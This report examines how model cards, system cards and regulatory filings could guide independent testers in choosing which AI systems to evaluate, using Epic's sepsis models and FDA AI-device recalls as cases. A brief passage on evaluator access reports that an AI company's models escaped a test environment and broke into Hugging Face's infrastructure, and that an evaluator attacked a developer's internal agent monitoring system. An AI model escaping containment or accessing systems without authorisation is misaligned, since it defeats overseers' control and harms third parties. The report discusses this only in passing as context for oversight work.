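# Using developers' documentation to decide which AI systems to test

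## What developers write about their AI systems, and how it can guide testing

AI developers publish model cards and safety reports alongside their models, give customers fact sheets, and file technical documents with regulators. Independent testers, who are neither the developer nor the seller of a system, run it on chosen inputs and measure what it does. Nobody can test every system in use, and reading a description costs far less than running a test, so testers can use these documents to help decide where to spend their budget. How much the documents help depends on who writes them, for whom, and whether anyone checks them.

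### The documents

Developers who publish model cards often state that they follow *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). The paper proposes that anyone who releases a machine-learning model publish with it a one- or two-page record of what the model is for, how its makers built it and how it performed in tests. One starting point for the proposal was the discovery by Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Errors of this kind came to light only after companies had put the systems to use. The proposed card therefore gives results separately for groups of people, for instance by age or skin type, and for combinations of groups. Its nine sections also cover intended uses, the choice of metrics, the test data, the training data and known caveats.

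Model cards are intended for readers ranging from engineers and policymakers to the people affected by a model's decisions. They require less of the writer than the list of sections suggests. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers may be unable to describe their training data, and did not ask anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques, so a card can have gaps and still be acceptable.

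A system card is longer than a model card. It covers a whole product or a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the state of the art), and it usually reports safety tests and safeguards. The wider scope is useful because the same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and rank recommendations in another, and a card for the classifier alone leaves that out. What developers put into either kind of card varies a good deal, as shown by a comparison in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Meta broke down the training data of its first LLaMA model by source, with percentages, but for Llama 2 it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or training method. NTIA complained that readers of such documents cannot tell whether a developer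 is hiding something or does not know it.

Unlike other documentation, files for regulators have contents that are at least partly set by law, and their readers have legal powers. Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain. In the United States, makers of medical devices must keep a design history file. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes this file as a record of every stage of development, together with a risk assessment that the maker has to keep up to date.

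A developer can publish a model card that no one outside the company has checked. Developers sometimes report outside tests in their system cards, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that they often leave out the method and sometimes don't name the tester, which makes the tests hard to follow up. A regulator may also read a developer's file closely without ever running the system.

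### What an independent test takes

To test an AI system's behaviour, a tester decides what would count as a fault, writes or buys tasks that would bring it out, obtains access to the system, runs the tasks, scores the results and publishes them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret their findings and report them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and data. They also require that evaluators be able to repeat the tests and continue evaluating over time. In the twelve African projects they examined, teams that designed an evaluation but didn't control the resources behind it achieved partial independence at most.

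Testing costs have risen with the move to agents, systems that act over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or roughly $500 to run one model once on one benchmark. *EarlyEval* (2026) also puts the cost at several hundred dollars for one pass of one agent through one of the cheaper coding benchmarks.

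Testing a system once is often not enough. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the website where many developers share their models, cites a benchmark on which performance can fall from 60% in single runs to 25% when a system must succeed in all eight of eight runs. Eight repeats would raise the cost of the $40,000 exercise to about $320,000, and $40,000 would cover eight repeats on only about ten of the 81 pairings. Some benchmarks cost much more to run, and the same article puts a single evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers, at about $9,500. Testers can cut older question-and-answer benchmarks to a hundredth of their size and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for agent benchmarks the saving is at best three- or fourfold. A smaller benchmark that preserves the ranking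 may still omit the one task in a thousand on which a system does something dangerous.

Money does not solve the problem of access. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier systems have only the access an ordinary user has. Those who see a model before release depend on the developer's goodwill. Some of them told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days to test where they used to get weeks, and testers often had to share a single connection with a usage cap (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

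Developers have begun to give outside evaluators deeper access, on a small scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first assessment inside a frontier developer to March 2026, when one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to investigate how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's infrastructure, but they could not query the model involved. In November OpenAI let in staff from four outside organisations, but one safety researcher told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

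Evaluators are also scarce. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies and safety officials describe the research community as small and close-knit, and that critics fault some evaluators for their ties to the companies they would examine. New laws may increase the number of evaluators, though they cover few systems so far. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), California will certify verification organisations but does not require developers to use them, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers.

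There are many AI systems to test. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 model cards. The number of models understates the testing needed, because, as Kalkar and colleagues insist, a test result holds only for one version of a system in one setting. One firm may use a model to screen job applicants while another uses the same model to draft emails, and only the screening may need an independent evaluation.

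Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which systems need scrutiny by criteria such as the severity of possible harm, the sensitivity of the data and the number of people affected. These criteria measure what is at stake if a system fails, but a tester cannot use them to work out which of fifty equally consequential hiring tools is likely to be failing now. The developers' own descriptions seem as if they could help with that.

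### Reading before testing

One precedent is Raji and colleagues' framework for internal audits, which a company's own staff carry out before a product launch. The audit has five stages. In scoping, the auditors review what the product is for and whom it could harm, with as little contact with the system as possible. In mapping, they find out who built what and begin a list of ways the product could fail. In artifact collection, they gather the development documents, including model cards, "in order to prioritize opportunities for testing". The fourth stage is testing, and the fifth is reflection, in which auditors and engineers weigh the results and either agree on remedies or abandon the product.

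The worked example is an invented photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors learn from the model card that someone might misuse the smile detector to detect happiness. A datasheet, a similar document for a dataset, shows that 77.8% of the people in the training pictures are 45 or younger. When the auditors test the detector, they find that it does worse for some under-represented groups.

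In Raji and colleagues' method, documents guide the choice of tests for a system that the company has already decided to audit. They do not cover "determining what systems to audit and why", which they consider equally important. The method may not carry over to outsiders choosing which systems to test. An internal auditor who finds a document missing can make the product team write it, or write it personally. An outsider usually sees the system's outputs and whatever the developer chose to release, and has to guess what a missing document means.

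Outsiders still start from developers' own accounts. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA expects self-assessments to be the usual starting point for independent ones, but warns that firms may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. A software trade association told the agency that mandatory publication would lead firms to examine themselves less thoroughly. The association had an interest in saying so, but its concern matters when choosing which systems to test, because developers have a reason to admit less if honest admissions make testing more likely.

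### Stated results, contradictions and silence

Testers can use any fact they know before testing as a signal, meaning a reason to pick one system over another. Documentation provides signals in three ways, which differ in how much the tester has to trust the writer.

Taking a stated result at face value requires the most trust. The tester compares the scores that developers report and tests only the systems with poor ones. This works if the developer measured the right thing under conditions close to real use and reported the results fully. Brundage and colleagues observe that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. A tester can also treat a stated result as a claim to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes outside assessments that confirm how a developer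 reached its conclusion from those that examine the same claim by other methods. Both kinds start from a claim, but neither helps the tester decide whose claim to examine.

Testers can look for contradictions in a developer's documentation without judging whether the developer is honest. If a developer recommends a diagnostic tool for all adults but describes test data only from patients over 60, there is a problem with the recommendation or the evidence for it, whatever the developer's motives. But a contradiction requires two statements on the same matter, and testers are much more likely to find one in 200 candid pages than in a single page. This method may well therefore lead them to test the more open companies' systems. Some contradictions will also turn out to be clerical errors.

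When documentation leaves out something it could have included, the tester has a reason to suspect the developer. Like a seller in a market, a developer with good news has every reason to share it, so a missing result suggests a bad one or a test that was never run. But developers also omit things for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, and NTIA's difficulty applies here too, because the documentation looks the same either way. To spot omissions, the tester also needs a list of what the documentation should contain. The model card's nine sections provide one, but a developer who isn't required to follow it may have used another.

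When nearly all reports omit the same information, the omission doesn't help a tester choose between systems. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, by developers and outside testers, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine points. The average was 0.15 for the integrity of the process, meaning how the organisers chose and paid the evaluators, and seventeen reports gave no information on it. A tester who treated that gap as a warning would have ruled out only three of the twenty. The average for access to the model was 0.35, with thirteen reports giving no information. Staufer and colleagues also graded only what the reports disclosed, so a team could earn full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed its work and explaining why. Someone would have to show that thin reports and weak tests go together before testers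 could use one as a sign of the other.

### Counting what a signal finds

Suppose 20 of 100 systems have the fault a tester is looking for. The base rate, the share of all systems with the fault, is 20%. The tester can run only 30 tests and picks systems by some signal, such as a missing section in the model card. Twelve of the 30 prove faulty. The hit rate, the share of tested systems that have the fault, is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The capture rate, the share of all faulty systems that the tester picked, is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

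Neither figure means much without a comparison to random selection. A random draw of 30 systems would include six faulty ones on average, giving a hit rate of 20% and a capture rate of 30%. The signal doubled both rates. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a random draw of 30 would include twelve or more faulty systems only about once in 550 attempts. Luck would be much harder to rule out with ten systems instead of a hundred. The signal still missed eight faulty systems, which remain in use.

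For a fixed number of tests, the hit rate and the capture rate rise and fall together, because the capture rate equals the hit rate times the number of tests, divided by the number of faulty systems. The rates can diverge when signals pick different numbers of systems. Suppose 20 systems are faulty. If only five cards contained an outright contradiction and four of those systems were faulty, the hit rate would be 80% and the capture rate 20%. If 90 cards lacked some item and all 20 faulty systems were among them, the capture rate would be 100%, but the hit rate would be 22%, barely better than choosing at random, and the tester could not run 90 tests anyway.

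Testing only the systems that a signal picks out gives the hit rate, but not the base rate or the capture rate, which also depend on the untested systems. Estimating those two rates requires spending part of the budget on randomly chosen systems. Tax offices and workplace inspectorates have formal methods for this, but AI testers have mostly had to rely on whatever later came to light through a test, a recall or an accident. The questions to ask about each such case are whether choosing systems by their documents would have worked better than choosing at random, and what it would have missed.

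## Epic's hospital prediction models: stated accuracy against measured accuracy

Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records, and in 2025 it had 41% of the inpatient market. It also offers hospitals models that use those records to predict, for example, which patients will deteriorate, return within 30 days of going home or miss an appointment. Epic writes its customers a "model brief" for each model, usually with an accuracy figure from its own tests. Outside researchers have since tested several of the models on other hospitals' patients, so their results can be compared with Epic's figures.

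The best known is the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and patients do better the sooner staff recognise and treat it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, with hundreds of hospitals between them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

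Epic states the accuracy of its models as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For sepsis, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it doesn't depend on the alert threshold or on how common sepsis is. This makes it convenient for comparing hospitals, but it also means that a model with a respectable AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when few patients have the condition.

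### The 2021 test in Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model from three sites, but in Michigan it was 0.63. Of the about 92 million possible pairs of one Michigan hospitalisation with sepsis and one without, the model in effect ranked some 34 million the wrong way round.

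The alerts also performed poorly. At a score of 6, the threshold Michigan had adopted from within Epic's suggested range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. Only 843 of these, 12%, involved sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two thirds of the total. Flagging 18% of hospitalisations at random would have caught about 18% of sepsis cases, and the model caught 33%, nearly twice as many. But in most of the cases it caught, the patient had received antibiotics promptly anyway. The model flagged 183 patients who had not, and staff would have had to review an average of 38 flagged hospitalisations to find each one.

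Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It counted the 183 patients in the model's favour because staff might otherwise have missed them. The low threshold could explain some of the false alarms, but a higher one would have left even more sepsis cases unflagged. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC, so it can't explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figure.

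### Two definitions of sepsis

Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, offered an explanation in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used hospital bills to decide who had sepsis, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Bills are a poor record of who was ill because billing practices differ between hospitals and between departments. Dating the onset from the intervention meant that Epic had developed the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, and clinicians miss some cases. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) use, and removed scores where the alert came only after a clinician had acted.

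Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic's figure could therefore be correct by the company's definitions and still mislead a hospital that wanted early warning of cases its staff had overlooked.

Two other results, both cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), fit this explanation. An outside study by Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnostic codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Kamran and colleagues found that the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they kept only the predictions it made before treatment began.

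Cull's patients were in a different hospital from Michigan's, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues isolated the effect better, though with a later version of the model. They ran it silently in a Massachusetts hospital group and scored the same 198,494 patient encounters against three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for federal hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. Changing only the definition changed the AUROC by up to 0.09. Michigan's result was 0.13 to 0.20 below Epic's, so differences between hospitals probably contributed too.

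Epic said the model's purpose was to find patients who are hard to recognise, but it had measured accuracy on patients whom clinicians had recognised. That contradiction might have made a careful reader suspicious before anyone ran a test, and it was a reason to run one. However, Epic said in 2021 that its accuracy measurements and information on training were on a website for its customers, so an independent tester would have needed to partner with a hospital to read them.

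### Choosing among five models

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) can be used to check how well stated accuracy works as a guide to which Epic model to test. It covers 22 journal articles from January 2018 to August 2025 that tested an Epic model on outside patients and gave an AUROC. Together, the articles include more than 2.3 million patients. Five models had at least two studies each, enough to pool the results into an average.

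| Model | Outside studies | AUROC stated by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 3 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.11 to 0.18 |
| Readmission | 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| End-of-life | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| No-show | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Epic's stated accuracy was higher than the measured accuracy for every model, though the difference is negligible for deterioration. Patel and colleagues single out sepsis, readmission and end-of-life because the margins of error around the two figures do not overlap for these models. Readmission is a borderline case, since its two margins meet at 0.73 after rounding. The criterion leaves out the no-show model, whose measured accuracy was 0.15 below Epic's figure, because Epic gave no margin of error for it.

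A tester who had only Epic's figures and started with the lowest would test readmission first, then no-show, sepsis, deterioration and end-of-life, taking sepsis as 0.795, the midpoint of its stated range. By measured AUROC, the order from worst to best is no-show, sepsis, readmission, end-of-life, deterioration. Readmission moves two places between the lists and each of the others moves one. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders is 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed.

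Despite the correlation of 0.6, testing the models with the lowest stated scores first would start with the readmission model, where Epic's figure was off by only 0.03. If a model counts as faulty when Epic overstated its AUROC by more than 0.1, three of the five are faulty. The first two tests would find one of them, a hit rate of 50%, which is slightly worse than the 60% expected from choosing at random.

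The stated scores are more useful for finding weak models than for finding models whose accuracy is overstated. Only the sepsis and no-show models have a pooled AUROC below 0.70, and both are among the three models with the lowest stated scores. Three models drawn at random would include both only three times in ten.

Five models are too few for a firm conclusion. Of the 120 possible orders, 21 would match the measured order at least as well as Epic's figures do, so chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in six. The correlation of 0.6 also depends on using the midpoint of Epic's range for the sepsis model. It drops to 0.5 with the bottom of the range, 0.76, and to 0.3 with the top, 0.83. Adding a sixth model, which predicts deaths in intensive care, raises the correlation from 0.6 to 0.77. Epic reported 0.90 for that model, and the only outside study found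 0.89.

The studies also covered different kinds of patients. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer and found 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered older adults in general and found 0.82. Epic's overstatement shrinks from 0.13 to 0.07 when measured against the third study alone. One of the two no-show studies covered people with HIV, and one readmission study, which found 0.51, covered only patients who went home on intravenous or injected antibiotics. Patel and colleagues suspect that poor results are less likely to be published, in which case the pooled figures are too high.

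Results for a single model varied a great deal between groups of patients, from 0.54 to 0.72 for sepsis, from 0.63 to 0.85 for deterioration and from 0.51 to 0.76 for readmission. Each of these ranges is wider than the 0.17 gap between the best and worst of the five averages. Where to test may therefore matter as much as which model to test, and some guidance on choosing hospitals exists outside Epic's documentation. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the first sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. A tester can learn a hospital's mix of patients without running the model.

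In this group, a missing accuracy figure would have been a poor guide to which model to test first. Patel and colleagues list no AUROC from Epic for a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed, but the one outside study of that model found an AUROC of 0.84, higher than the average for any of the five.

### The second version

In response to the meta-analysis, Epic told TechTarget that most of the pooled studies had tested its first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). It pointed to its current sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients, and to an independent test of that model at four health systems.

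*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. Epic staff had told the researchers in a video meeting that the model's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 in the company's tests. The researchers measured 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 across the four systems. Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients.

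Epic's figure for the new version was about right at two systems and too low at the others. Most alerts were still false. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Anyone who had Epic's own numbers should have expected this, since Dutta and colleagues put the company's range at 14% to 20% for the same threshold.

The new AUROCs call for some caution for two reasons. The researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted staff to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help determine who counts as septic under Sepsis-3. However, sepsis rates stayed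 level after the switch to version 2, so a large effect is unlikely.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 without local tuning, over 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Local tuning therefore doesn't seem to explain why the stated and measured figures now agree. They may agree because the definition of sepsis changed. Epic trained version 2 on Sepsis-3, which these outside researchers also used, so Epic and the researchers were now measuring nearly the same thing.

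Tuttle and colleagues then analysed the same stays hour by hour and got 0.62 instead of 0.86. In the first analysis they had given each stay a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset if the patient developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay if not. In the second they took the highest score of the previous two hours, at each hour of the stay, and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 in the first analysis to 24 in the second.

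Using a single score per stay makes the model look better in several ways. Researchers can pick out the eight hours before onset only because they know afterwards when sepsis began, and any false alarm earlier in that patient's stay isn't counted. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for those with it, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. The hourly analysis is closer to the position of a nurse looking at an alert, who doesn't know whether sepsis will begin in the next eight hours.

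Other teams did not find such a steep drop. Wong, Currey and colleagues scored individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon and found an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85, while Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours. Both teams had locally tuned models. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so their figure probably excludes any advantage the model gained from most sepsis beginning soon after arrival. Still, Epic could accurately have reported either 0.86 or 0.62 for those three hospitals. A tester comparing two vendors' figures needs to know how each was calculated.

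Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations were running version 2 and that more than 100 still had version 1. The stated scores would have been a good guide for a tester choosing between them, since Epic's range for version 1, 0.76 to 0.83, was lower than its range for version 2.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) also found that a model predicted sepsis less well than its vendor had reported. The study covered two pediatric emergency departments that used the model to prompt nurses, and its accuracy estimate accounted for the alert threshold and for when alerts arrived in practice. After the departments introduced the model, children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. They also received antibiotics about ten minutes sooner, though that result was of borderline statistical significance,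 and changes in deaths and intensive care were too small to distinguish from chance. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as greater attention to sepsis among staff. But a model that falls short of its stated accuracy may still be worth using, and an AUROC alone isn't enough to decide whether it is.

### The federal model card rule

Epic chose what to tell its customers about version 1. From 2024 a federal rule known as HTI-1 set requirements for this kind of documentation. Developers who supply predictive tools as part of certified health record software must give users a set of facts about each tool, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. These facts, which the rule calls "source attributes", include the tool's intended use and users, the patients it is for, its known risks, the nature of its training data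 and how the developer had it validated externally. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, refers to the requirement as the AI model card. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments, and 99% of them reported having it in 2024.

In December 2025 ONC proposed dropping the model card requirement as part of a deregulation package called HTI-5. It argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, and said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It also found no research showing that the cards had helped hospitals evaluate AI. Developers of certified software had complained that technology companies outside the programme could sell similar tools without meeting the requirement.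 ONC expected that removing it would encourage innovation.

The California Department of Justice (2026) answered these points in a letter opposing the change. It had been asking hospitals about such tools since 2022, and many had said that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased and could not see how the vendor had built it. The department argued that ONC should improve the cards if clinicians found them hard to use. It cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency in AI as important. It also rejected the complaint about unequal treatment, saying that oversight missing some companies is no reason to exempt the others. The American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed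 rule*.

Neither side had much evidence on whether the cards led anyone to better decisions. California showed only that hospitals wanted the information, and the survey's respondents belonged to a coalition that promotes such cards. ONC's point about clinicians is plausible, but the people most likely to use a card are those who decide whether to buy or test a tool. For them, the sepsis model is a case in favour of the requirement. Its measured accuracy fell short of the stated figure because of how Epic had labelled its training data and dated the onset of illness. A card with only the AUROC would have done little good, but one covering training data and validation is the natural place to state those choices.

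ONC published the final rule on October 28, 2026. It kept many other requirements it had proposed to remove, but dropped the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Developers will also no longer have to submit plans for testing their certified software in real-world use, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The model card requirement ends on December 28, 2026. Developers may still have to provide some information under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for tools that count as medical devices, Food and Drug Administration rules.

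Developers may still supply model cards under the final rule. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their software agreements, since contracts will now have to secure much of what certification used to guarantee. A hospital can, for example, make a purchase conditional on the vendor disclosing how it defined sepsis. Independent testers, who buy nothing from the vendor, will depend on hospitals that are willing to share that definition and whose contracts allow it.

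## AI medical devices in the United States: does missing evidence predict recalls?

AI medical devices are far more numerous than Epic's hospital prediction models, and much of their documentation is public, whereas Epic's went mainly to its customers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, publishes a list of devices that use AI. The list had more than 1,600 entries in 2026, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA also posts makers' summaries of their evidence and keeps a public database of recalls. Researchers have matched the summaries with the recalls to find out whether makers recall devices with thin evidence more often.

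### Clearance, summaries and recalls

Most AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show that its device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale, called the predicate. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* describes such a device as "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. FDA's *Content of a 510(k)* states that most devices cleared this way need no clinical data, and that the average submission is about 35 pages long.

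The FDA posts the maker's summary online 30 days after clearing a device. The summary must name the predicate, describe the device and its intended use, and discuss any clinical tests that the finding of equivalence is based on. It may not include raw data or trade secrets. A maker can instead file a "statement" promising to send the safety and effectiveness information, free and within 30 days, to anyone who asks in writing. An outside tester who finds no summary for such a device can request this information from the company.

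These rules make an omission easier to interpret in a summary than in a voluntary model card. If a summary mentions no clinical study, FDA probably didn't rely on one, although the maker may have run a study and left it out of the submission.

FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines a recall as any correction or removal a company makes to address a device that violates FDA law. Repairing the device, adjusting its settings or changing its label can all count, so a recalled device may well stay in use. FDA can order a recall, but companies start nearly all of them themselves. The agency sorts recalls into three classes, from Class I, where serious harm or death is reasonably likely, to Class III, where the device is unlikely to hurt anyone.

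### How complete the summaries are

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, scored the summaries against FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare. Its six principles are fairness, universality (whether a device works at other sites and on other equipment), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The researchers searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for related keywords, then reviewed them by hand, giving credit only for actual evidence. They excluded 586 summaries that had none and scored the remaining 519. Of these, 128 also had no evidence on any principle, and no summary covered all six. In total, about 65% of the 1,105 summaries had no evidence on any principle.

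Evidence was most common for robustness, in 299 summaries, and least common for explainability, in 18. Newer summaries were no more complete overall, although the share of scored summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. Salih and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing evidence may exist but not have been reported.

Many summaries lack more basic facts too. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices and found that 47% had no reported study design, 53% had no reported sample size and 95.5% had no demographic description of the patients. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that only 29% of the 168 devices that FDA authorised in 2024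 had summaries giving both sensitivity (the share of sick patients that a device classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it classifies correctly).

A gap that 95% of devices share does little to help a tester choose among them. The devices split more evenly on whether a clinical study was reported. In Windecker, Baj and colleagues' *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), 505 of 903 devices had a reported clinical performance study. For another 218, the maker stated that there had been no study, and for the remaining 180, it didn't say whether there had been one. The 505 aren't equally well documented, since about half of the reports omit the study's design.

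### Recalls among 950 devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024. They used the summaries to sort the devices into those with a prospective trial, those tested only on existing patient data and those with no reported validation. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many of them more than once. These devices had 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a recall with a device as one event. Of these events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

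Lee and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 60 recalled devices out of 950 give odds of 60 to 890, or about 0.067. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference. The odds ratio for recall was 2.8 for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 for devices made by publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Both intervals lie well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain either result. The researchers adjusted each ratio for the other factor, the device's medical specialty and whether FDA had cleared it before 2020.

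The recalled devices without reported validation also had more recall events, averaging 3.4 each compared with about 2 for the others. These averages imply that roughly 45 of the 60 recalled devices had no reported validation. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies is "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". Missing validation is correlated with recalls, which is enough for choosing what to test, but the data don't establish that more validation would have prevented the recalls.

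### Recalls among 903 devices

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, got a weaker result for missing evidence. They took Windecker's 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43 by the end of August 2024, and modelled the time to recall. Unlike a simple count, this method accounts for how little time a recently cleared device has had to go wrong. The hazard is the rate at which makers recall devices not yet recalled. A hazard ratio compares this rate between two groups, and again 1 means no difference.

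Devices with missing information on clinical studies had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had a study, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in this interval. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect, or with a slightly lower hazard for the devices with missing information. Ren and colleagues still treat missing information as a risk factor because they had set their threshold at an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1. A factor can meet that threshold with an almost 20% probability that it has no effect or lowers the hazard.

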